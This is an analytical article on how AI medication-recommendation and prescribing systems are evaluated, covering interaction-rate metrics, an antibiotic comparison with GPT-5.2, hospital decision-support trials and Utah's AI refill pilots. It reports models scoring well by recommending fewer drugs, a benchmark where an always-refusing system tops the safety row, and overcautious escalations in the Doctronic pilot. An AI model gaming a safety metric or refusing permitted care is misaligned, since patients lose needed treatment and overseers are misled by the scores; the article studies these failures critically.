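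Fan and colleagues reduced TWOSIDES to 60 side effects and at most 1,000 drug pairs, then converted the result into a graph of drug classes. During training, the program penalizes pairs flagged in the graph and adjusts the weight of its safety terms according to the DDI rate on a validation set. The main test result, a DDI rate of 0.0948 compared with 0.1875 for an earlier model, is calculated from the same graph, so interactions that were filtered out can't affect either figure.

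The team also scored IngMamba with a denser graph of active ingredients, and its rate was 0.2063. They didn't score the earlier model this way, so it's unclear whether IngMamba improves on it by this measure. Like the first graph, this one comes from TWOSIDES and was used in training. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate is evidence of avoiding known risks but doesn't establish safety in general.

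The overlap can extend beyond training. In *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records*, the DrugBank score behind SEMPA's filter is also part of the feedback the system uses to rewrite its own instructions. DrugBank therefore shapes the output twice before the evaluation uses it again, which is another reason to prefer the team's audit with independent criteria.

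Scoring the model against a second interaction list would improve the evaluation with little extra work. Most interactions appear in only one of the major lists, so a second list would test many pairs that the model was never trained to avoid. The second list wouldn't be fully independent if its editors had read the same drug labels. But a model that does well on the first list and no better on the second than it did before the constraints were added has mostly learned the first list.

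The second premise also needs a comparison with current care. "Less often" usually means less often than another model, but patients now get treatment chosen by doctors. A model can break rules half as often as another model and still break them more often than the doctors it's supposed to help. Fan and colleagues report that the earlier model in the IngMamba study had a DDI rate two to four times as high as that of published models, but they don't report the rate in the doctors' prescriptions.

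### Fewer drugs, fewer violations

A model can also break fewer rules by recommending fewer drugs. Suppose 1% of all drug pairs are flagged at random. A set of ten drugs has 45 pairs and a 36% chance of containing at least one flagged pair, while a set of five drugs has ten pairs and a 10% chance. Halving the number of drugs cuts the violation rate by almost three quarters, even though the model is no better at choosing them.

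The DDI rate partly corrects for this because it divides by the number of pairs, so dropping drugs at random would leave it about the same on average. But training most heavily penalizes drugs with many flagged partners, and SafeDrug recommended fewer drugs as its target got stricter. Chen and colleagues describe SafeDrug as making conservative recommendations to satisfy its penalty. A model that recommends nothing gets a perfect score, because scoring programs such as the one in IngMamba return a rate of zero when a set contains no pairs.

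The developers of *MedConsultBench* ran a test that shows the problem clearly. They scored a system that refuses every request for medical advice on 50 cases, alongside GPT-5.1:

| Measure | System that always refuses | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans without a serious drug error | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Main diagnoses identified (F1 score) | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Necessary information collected | 0.00 | 0.81 |

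The benchmark also scores diagnosis and questioning, so its full results show the refusals. The first row alone would lead a reader to choose the system that treats no patients.

Agarwal and colleagues held the set size fixed, which removes the advantage of short prescriptions, but a program can still replace a necessary drug with an unnecessary one. At their strictest limit, exact selection replaced about 3.4 of the 27 drugs per patient. The doctor had prescribed 1.36 of the drugs it removed but only 0.80 of the replacements, so the new set contained fewer of the drugs the doctor had chosen.

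Evaluators therefore need to count omissions separately. For each condition that calls for drug treatment, they can check whether the recommended set contains an accepted drug that the patient can take. The START criteria provide such checks for common conditions in older people. Counting omissions is also fairer to short prescriptions than fixing the set size, which gives a model no credit for leaving out a drug the patient doesn't need.

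### Agreement with past prescriptions

Most recommender papers don't count omissions. Their evidence that nothing else got worse is that the model still agrees with past prescriptions, usually measured by Jaccard similarity. Suppose a doctor prescribed amiodarone, warfarin and simvastatin, and two models recommend:

| Model | Recommended set | Jaccard similarity | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
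| A | amiodarone, warfarin, pravastatin | 0.5 | a different statin, which avoids the high-priority interaction |
| B | amiodarone, simvastatin, vitamin D | 0.5 | no blood thinner, and the high-priority interaction remains |

Each set and the prescription contain four different drugs between them and share two, so the two models get the same score. Model A's change is probably an improvement, but model B's could lead to a stroke. More generally, Fan and colleagues point out that a recommendation counts as an error when it differs from the record, even if it's clinically better.

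Matching by drug class would give model A a perfect score, but it hides harmful swaps within a class. The choice of matching can also change the size of the improvement a paper reports. SEMPA's Jaccard similarity, which requires the same drug name, is 1.5% higher than SafeDrug's, but its F1 score, which gives credit for any drug in the right class, is 57.7% higher.

Using the DDI rate and Jaccard similarity together is inconsistent. The DDI rate counts every flagged pair as an error, even when a doctor prescribed it, while Jaccard similarity treats every prescribed drug as correct. A model that corrects a real prescribing mistake therefore improves on the first measure and gets worse on the second. Both scores change in the same way when a model drops a necessary drug because an overcautious list flags it. Neither score uses any information about how the patient did on the recorded prescription.

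### The antibiotic study

*Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with doctors, using 493 admissions to the internal medicine department of a Bucharest hospital between 2020 and 2024. All the patients had an infection diagnosis and received antibiotics within a day, when doctors often don't yet know which bacterium is responsible. In February 2026, the team gave GPT-5.2 a structured summary of each patient's first 24 hours, along with data on local resistance, and asked it to choose the antibiotics.

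The rules covered three kinds of broad-spectrum treatment that hospitals try to save for patients who need it, because overuse encourages resistance. These were carbapenems, drugs that act against the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, and drugs against MRSA, a resistant form of staphylococcus. A regimen broke a rule if it included one of these without a recorded reason, such as septic shock, a recent hospital stay or earlier MRSA. The results were:

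| | Model followed the rules | Model broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed the rules | 393 | 16 |
| Clinician broke a rule | 76 | 8 |

Clinicians broke a rule in 84 admissions (17.0%) and GPT-5.2 in 24 (4.9%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 also used these drugs in fewer admissions, 195 compared with 289. If it had broken a rule as often per use as the clinicians did, it would have had about 57 violations. Less frequent use therefore explains a little under half of the gap, and the rest comes from matching the drugs more closely to the recorded reasons.

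How much a low violation rate indicates about safety depends on the rules. The study team wrote them for this comparison, and nobody has validated them externally. The rules treat an unrecorded reason as no reason, so a doctor who saw a patient getting worse but didn't document it would count as breaking a rule. This didn't affect the model, which worked from the same kind of structured facts that the rules test. Some of those facts may have entered the record after the doctor had chosen the treatment. A model that tends toward standard guideline choices will also do well on rules built from guidelines, which Antonie and colleagues call "framework dependence".

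The rules also cover only one kind of mistake, choosing too broad an antibiotic, which promotes resistance. Choosing one that is too narrow can leave a severe infection untreated, but it doesn't break a rule. GPT-5.2 recommended no antibiotic for five patients whose doctors had given them one, and these recommendations counted as compliant. Five cases can't explain the gap, but the violation rate doesn't measure whether the recommendation was safe for those patients.

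Some evidence suggests that the narrower choices didn't sacrifice coverage. In the 158 admissions where laboratory tests could show whether the chosen drugs worked against the patient's bacterium, the model's choice was active in 110 and the clinicians' in 97. In ten admissions, the clinician's choice was active and the model's was not. However, patients with usable cultures differ from the others, and the resistance data given to the model could include bacteria found later in the same year.

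Clinicians never saw the model's recommendations, so no patient was treated based on them. In 70% of admissions, the model and the clinician chose no antibiotic in common, so even complete outcome data would reveal little about the model's choices. The study is good evidence that GPT-5.2, given a tidy summary, follows three written rules more closely than these clinicians did. That makes the model a reasonable candidate for a trial, and Antonie and colleagues suggest first running it live with its output hidden from clinicians.

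### What a better measure would contain

An evaluation that supported all three premises would report several things separately. The running example, in a patient who needs treatment for an irregular heartbeat, shows what each would add:

| Component | What to record | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | patients with a high-priority interaction, counted apart from those who need only monitoring | amiodarone with simvastatin is high-priority, amiodarone with warfarin calls for monitoring |
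| Patient context | dose, organ function, allergies and planned tests | amiodarone with warfarin passes if the dose is lower and someone has ordered the blood tests |
| Omissions | conditions left without suitable treatment | a set with no drug for the heartbeat fails, even if it has no flagged pair |
| Independent rules | violations of rules that played no part in training, filtering or tuning | a second interaction list can flag pairs that the first one missed |
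| Clinical outcomes | bleeding, organ damage, readmission and death | whether patients bleed less or have fewer strokes |

If these measures were added into one score, a gain on interactions could hide a loss on omissions. Developers can report the first four from existing records, although context will often be incomplete. Outcomes are much harder to measure because serious drug injuries are uncommon. If 2% of patients suffer one and a model lowers this to 1.5%, a trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas 493 admissions were enough to detect a difference in rule violations. Violation counts are therefore useful for choosing which models to test in a trial, but finding out whether a model reduces harm requires measuring outcomes in patients treated with its help.

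## Evidence from hospitals and prescribing pilots

The most direct test of a constrained model would compare outcomes between patients whose care is guided by the model alone and patients whose care is guided by the same model plus enforced rules. Hospital studies rarely make this comparison. Trials have mostly tested rules without a model, because most hospital prescribing software still runs on rules alone. Newer studies test a combined system or a language model, often without a rule-free version for comparison.

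### Alert fatigue

A rule-only system checks each new order against its rules and alerts the prescriber when one applies. The prescriber can change the order or override the alert, and prescribers override most alerts. Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, cite an override rate of 73% for South Korea's national checking system in large hospitals and rates of 62% to 95% in other countries. They attribute the Korean rate largely to alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many unhelpful alerts that they stop considering each one.

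Overriding an alert can be the right decision, as when a doctor knowingly combines amiodarone with warfarin and monitors the patient. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts warrant changing the order. A doctor who judges every alert correctly will override 90, while a tired doctor who overrides 95 has missed at least five dangerous orders. The two rates are so close that the override rate alone can't distinguish good judgment from fatigue. Counting the dangerous combinations that patients receive is more informative.

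### Fewer alerts in nine Dutch intensive care units

In a Dutch trial published in *The Lancet* in 2024, researchers adapted the alert software in nine intensive care units so that it warned physicians only about interactions considered high-risk in intensive care. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which all units start with their usual system and switch to the new one at different times, in random order. The units that haven't switched yet show whether practice is changing for other reasons.

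The trial included 9,887 adults who received at least two drugs. Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch and 26.2 after it, a raw drop of 26%. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, which accounted for part of this drop, the researchers estimated a reduction of 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

The result supports using a short list of rules when a busy person has to act on them. But the 12% reduction combines two effects, because five of the nine units replaced a broad set of interaction alerts and the other four had no such alerts before. About seven in eight high-risk combinations remained. Some of those patients may have needed the combination, which an alert, unlike a ban, still allows.

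The trial did not test a learned model, and only part of its lesson applies to one. Clinician fatigue matters when a rule check refers cases to a clinician, but not when a program enforces a hard limit.

There is less evidence on patient harm. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 68 trials in which rule-based decision support improved physicians' prescribing behavior by a modest 4.4% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.2%), but this figure doesn't measure injuries. Jeong and colleagues cite studies in which such systems reduced adverse drug events, but give no pooled estimate. The Dutch trial's main outcome was the number of drug combinations given, and even with almost 10,000 patients it was too small to reliably detect a modest fall in serious drug injuries.

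### A Korean system that combines rules with a classifier

Jeong and colleagues built a system that helps hospital pharmacists check orders for blood thinners. It has 44 rules about the patient, covering matters such as kidney function, weight, dose and length of treatment, and 1,129 interaction rules. The rules come from Korean drug labels and commercial references. The system also has a classifier, a model that estimates the probability $p$ that an order will need a pharmacist's intervention. It learned from 75,200 orders placed at one hospital in 2020, including 812 in which pharmacists had intervened over an error. The system combines the two parts as follows:

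$$
\text{risk} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the order breaks a rule} \\ p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The classifier can add alerts but can't cancel those raised by the rules. If an order breaks a rule and the classifier assigns it a risk of 0.02, the pharmacist still sees a risk of 1. This prevents a model trained on past practice from suppressing alerts for violations that used to be common. However, the combined system raises at least as many alerts as the rules would alone, and it can't rank the rule alerts by urgency because they all have the same risk.

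Some dosing rules also depend on why the patient takes the drug, which the program infers from the record. It selects treatment of a blood clot if the patient was recently diagnosed with one, prevention after surgery if orthopedics ordered the drug around the time of an operation, and atrial fibrillation in all other cases. The inferred reason matched the one pharmacists found in the chart for 252 of 284 orders (89%). For the other 32, the program could have applied the wrong dosing rule.

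A pilot in late 2023 produced 667 alerts, of which 87% were technically correct, meaning that they fired as designed on the patient's actual data. Among other faults, the program had used outdated laboratory results and miscalculated how long patients had been on treatment. The team revised nine rules and added six. They then tested the finished system at the original hospital (A) and two others:

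| Test in 2024 | Orders | Alerts | Alerts that needed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, two days | 466 | 88 (18.9%) | 12 (13.6%) |
| Hospital B, five days | 966 | 310 (32.1%) | 82 (26.5%) |
| Hospital C, five days | 417 | 117 (28.1%) | 22 (18.8%) |
| Hospital C, one day | 31 | 7 (22.6%) | 4 (57.1%) |

Pharmacists at hospital A considered 86% of the alerts useful, compared with 26% at hospital B. Part of this gap may exist because hospital B's pharmacists applied a stricter standard, despite joint training. An alert could count as useful if it led to a careful review, even if the order stayed the same, and most of hospital A's useful alerts were of this kind. At hospital B, the number of useful alerts equaled the number that needed intervention. Either way, a hospital can't assume that its staff will value the alerts as much as the developers' colleagues did.

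The system caught all 120 orders that needed intervention. Jeong and colleagues urge caution because the tests were short and included few such orders. At hospital A, a system that misses one error in five would still have about a 7% chance of catching all 12. The training data may also be flawed. Pharmacists intervened in 1.1% of orders in 2020, but at least two pharmacists reviewed every order in the 2024 test at the same hospital and found errors in 2.6%. If routine review missed some errors in 2020, the classifier learned to treat those orders as acceptable.

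The main results are for the rules and classifier together, so they don't show how much each contributes. Jeong and colleagues cite an earlier French study in which a hybrid approach detected prescribing errors more accurately and reliably. That study is more relevant to whether the two work better together, but it concerns finding errors, not preventing injuries.

### Pharmacists working with a language model

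Ong and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model now several generations old, as an alternative to rule-based alerts. They put 91 errors into 40 invented patient cases from 16 specialties, then had six pharmacists in Singapore look for the errors with and without the model's help.

Pharmacists found 46% of the errors when working alone and 61% with the model, but the differences between pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Pharmacists with the model found 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm, about 1.5 times as many as without it. There were only 29 such errors, so the difference was roughly six errors.

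Pharmacists found fewer dosing errors, one of the most common types in the test, with the model's help (43%) than alone (52%). Ong and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't learned up-to-date dosing guidelines, and that wrong suggestions can mislead users. Explicit rules are easiest to write for dosing, so a rule check might have prevented some of the missed errors. The study didn't test this because the team left out existing rule-based systems, which they considered too varied to standardize.

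The researchers compared language models with and without retrieved reference text. The text improved every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, so they used that model without the text.

A more recent study from Shanghai, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer benefit from reference text. It used Qwen3-14B, a small open model that ran inside the hospital's network. The program looks up each drug by its code and adds the matching parts of the drug label to the prompt. If it finds no match, it refers the drug to a pharmacist instead of treating it as safe.

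On 213 real prescriptions, the label text reduced the share of answers with a false statement from 19.7% to 4.7%. The team also had two junior pharmacists review the prescriptions. For each prescription, one worked alone and the other had the model's output:

| | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions found | 34 of 62 | 61 of 62 |
| Appropriate prescriptions passed | 142 of 151 | 146 of 151 |
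| Average review time | 2.33 minutes | 1.12 minutes |

The review time excludes the model's running time. The model alone flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions but also 15 appropriate ones, so the pharmacists helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

None of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction or a confirmed contraindication. Most of the errors were drugs that didn't fit the recorded diagnosis. The study is therefore good evidence that label text helps a small model with such mismatches, but it isn't evidence about interaction rules. Liu and colleagues also incorrectly describe the Singapore result as a significant improvement.

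### What the hospital studies compared

| Study | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch trial | high-risk alerts only, against a unit's earlier alerts or none | high-risk combinations given to patients |
| Jeong and colleagues | none (the combined system's alerts, checked by pharmacists) | orders that needed intervention |
| Ong and colleagues | pharmacists with and without a model | errors found in invented cases |
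| Liu and colleagues | pharmacists with and without a model, and the model with and without label text | errors found and false statements made |

The Dutch trial provides the strongest evidence because it randomized the order in which the units switched and measured what patients received. Liu and colleagues come closest to comparing a model with the same model plus rules, but putting rules in a prompt doesn't force the model to follow them. A hospital group could test enforced rules using the Dutch design. Every unit would start with the same model and add an enforced rule check at a randomly chosen time.

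### What Utah allows software to prescribe

In Utah, software proposes prescriptions for real patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree not to enforce certain licensing rules against a company for up to 12 months at a time while the office studies the results. The agreements aren't endorsements, and patients who are harmed can still sue.

Doctronic, whose refill service went live in January 2026, has the broadest permission. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, its software can renew existing prescriptions for 192 common drugs. Legion Health's pilot covers a narrower set of psychiatric drugs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health's software goes further in one respect, because it can diagnose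 acne and write the first prescription. The office describes the limits on that pilot in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The main terms are:

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted drugs | 192 drugs at signing | maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants | creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid |
| Excluded | controlled substances, new prescriptions, changes to treatment | the same, plus benzodiazepines and antipsychotics | controlled substances and oral acne drugs, including isotretinoin |
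| Cases the software must escalate or block | conflicting records, complex cases, possible drug complications | suicidality, mania, severe side effects, pregnancy | patients under 18, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, contraindications, organ impairment |
| First stage | a physician approves each renewal for 250 patients | a physician approves 250 renewals, with over 98% agreement required | two physicians approve every prescription |
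| Second stage | physicians review the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterward | physicians review the next 1,000 afterward, with over 99% agreement required | weekly review afterward, once agreement reaches 95% with no missed hard stops |
| Third stage | monthly review of 5% to 10% | monthly random sample | monthly review of at least 10% |

Patients in all three pilots can ask for a human clinician. Nolla's pilot, the newest, has a 12-month term that starts when the service becomes available to customers (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review decisions afterward up to the 500th.

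A list of permitted drugs is a hard constraint, and it fails more safely than an interaction list because it blocks any drug that nobody considered. An interaction list would allow that drug. Nolla's list is short and omits isotretinoin, which causes severe birth defects, so the model can't prescribe it even if it makes a serious error.

Doctronic's list offers less protection against interactions because it limits what the software renews, not what the patient takes. The list includes simvastatin but not amiodarone. A patient who gets amiodarone from a cardiologist could still ask Doctronic to renew simvastatin, and only the interaction check could catch the interaction. The agreement requires the software to review all the patient's current medications, but it doesn't name an interaction list or specify which severity grade must trigger escalation. Legion's triggers, such as pregnancy or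 suicidality, are much more specific, so an auditor can more easily test whether the software follows them.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, contraindications and new interactions, and that patients who renew without that review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

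The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to help review the data and later proposals.

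The first point is a good reason not to treat the pilot as an emergency, but it doesn't address the board's concern about what happens when physicians stop approving renewals in advance. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The American College of Physicians (ACP) also objected to this goal, writing that the software's agreement with physicians doesn't by itself show that it is safe to use independently.

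In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledged one of the critics' main points, that Doctronic's software can see which drugs a patient has received but doesn't reliably have laboratory results, blood pressure readings or doctors' notes. Metformin, for example, is on Doctronic's list, but the software can't apply the label's kidney limits without a recent kidney test, however well those limits are encoded.

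The office considered requiring access to the patient's health record, or a video visit if the record wasn't available, but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of these and record the reasons of those who decline. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information, and that a strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. In the same memorandum, the office acknowledged that these comparisons are imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and missing records matter most in long-term illness. It also wrote that the permitted list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposed mandatory blood tests for several drugs on that list.

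Those proposals show how vague safeguards can become executable rules:

- The office wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, off the list.
- Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, planned procedures, and newly started aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers. Any "yes" would go to a physician.
- Patients on these three drugs would also need current laboratory results on file and regular physician visits.
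- The software could not renew short courses of steroids on its own.

Even these rules have gaps. The bleeding rule omits ticagrelor, another drug on the list that prevents clots. The questions also apply only when the patient requests the blood thinner, so if a patient on apixaban asks to renew naproxen, a painkiller also on the list, the software has to rely on its general interaction check.

The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from Doctronic's list. It also changed the condition for leaving the first stage. Originally, 250 patients in total were enough, little more than one per drug. Now a group of drugs can advance only after physicians have approved 250 prescriptions within that group and the office agrees. This is an improvement for less common drugs, because a strong record with blood-pressure pills no longer counts toward independent renewal of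 blood thinners. The medical board has also set up a working group that meets regularly with the office and reviews new proposals.

### The first results from Utah

In May, Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one physician. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

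The second review covered only cases in which the first physician had doubts, so it could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician might also have questioned some of the renewals that the first had approved. The 91% figure is therefore fairer to compare with the other pilots' thresholds. It would fall short of both Legion's 98% and Nolla's 95%, although the pilots may not define agreement in the same way. Doctronic's published agreement calls for a benchmark but doesn't give a number.

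The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The physicians also judged each renewal from the information that the software had collected. If the software did not ask about a new drug, the reviewer might not know to ask either and would agree with its decision. Some reviewers did notice missing information and, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, sometimes wanted laboratory results to confirm that a renewal was appropriate.

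The state welcomed the overcaution and said it wasn't in a hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This could spare patients unnecessary delays, but the earlier agreement rate would then describe an older version of the software. In a commentary summarized by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may change a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook. Bressman has also argued for common standards that software would have to meet before practicing medicine, much as doctors need a license.

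After about three months, an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. The company's analysis found that disagreements between the software and physicians carried at most minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office judged that safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. These results are reassuring about the supervised service, but they provide little evidence of how the software would perform unsupervised, because physicians had approved every prescription.

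The staged reviews detect frequent errors much better than rare ones. If the true rate of serious errors is $q$, the chance of seeing none in 250 prescriptions is $(1-q)^{250}$. This is still 5% when $q$ is 1.2%, so finding no serious errors in 250 prescriptions can't rule out a rate of about one in 84. Finding none in another 1,000 would lower that limit to about 0.24%, or one in 420. This may be low enough for vitamin D but too high for apixaban, where an error can cause a stroke or a major bleed.

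The state has started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, which should ease the concern that the company's own physicians did the reviewing. An independent reviewer can't tell whether the rules made the software safer, because no pilot compares it with a version without them. The pilots also lack a comparison group of similar patients who renew through their own doctors. The office plans to collect most of its data on benefits in later stages, once it is satisfied about safety, so the decision to stop approving each renewal in advance will be based mainly on agreement rates and incident reports.
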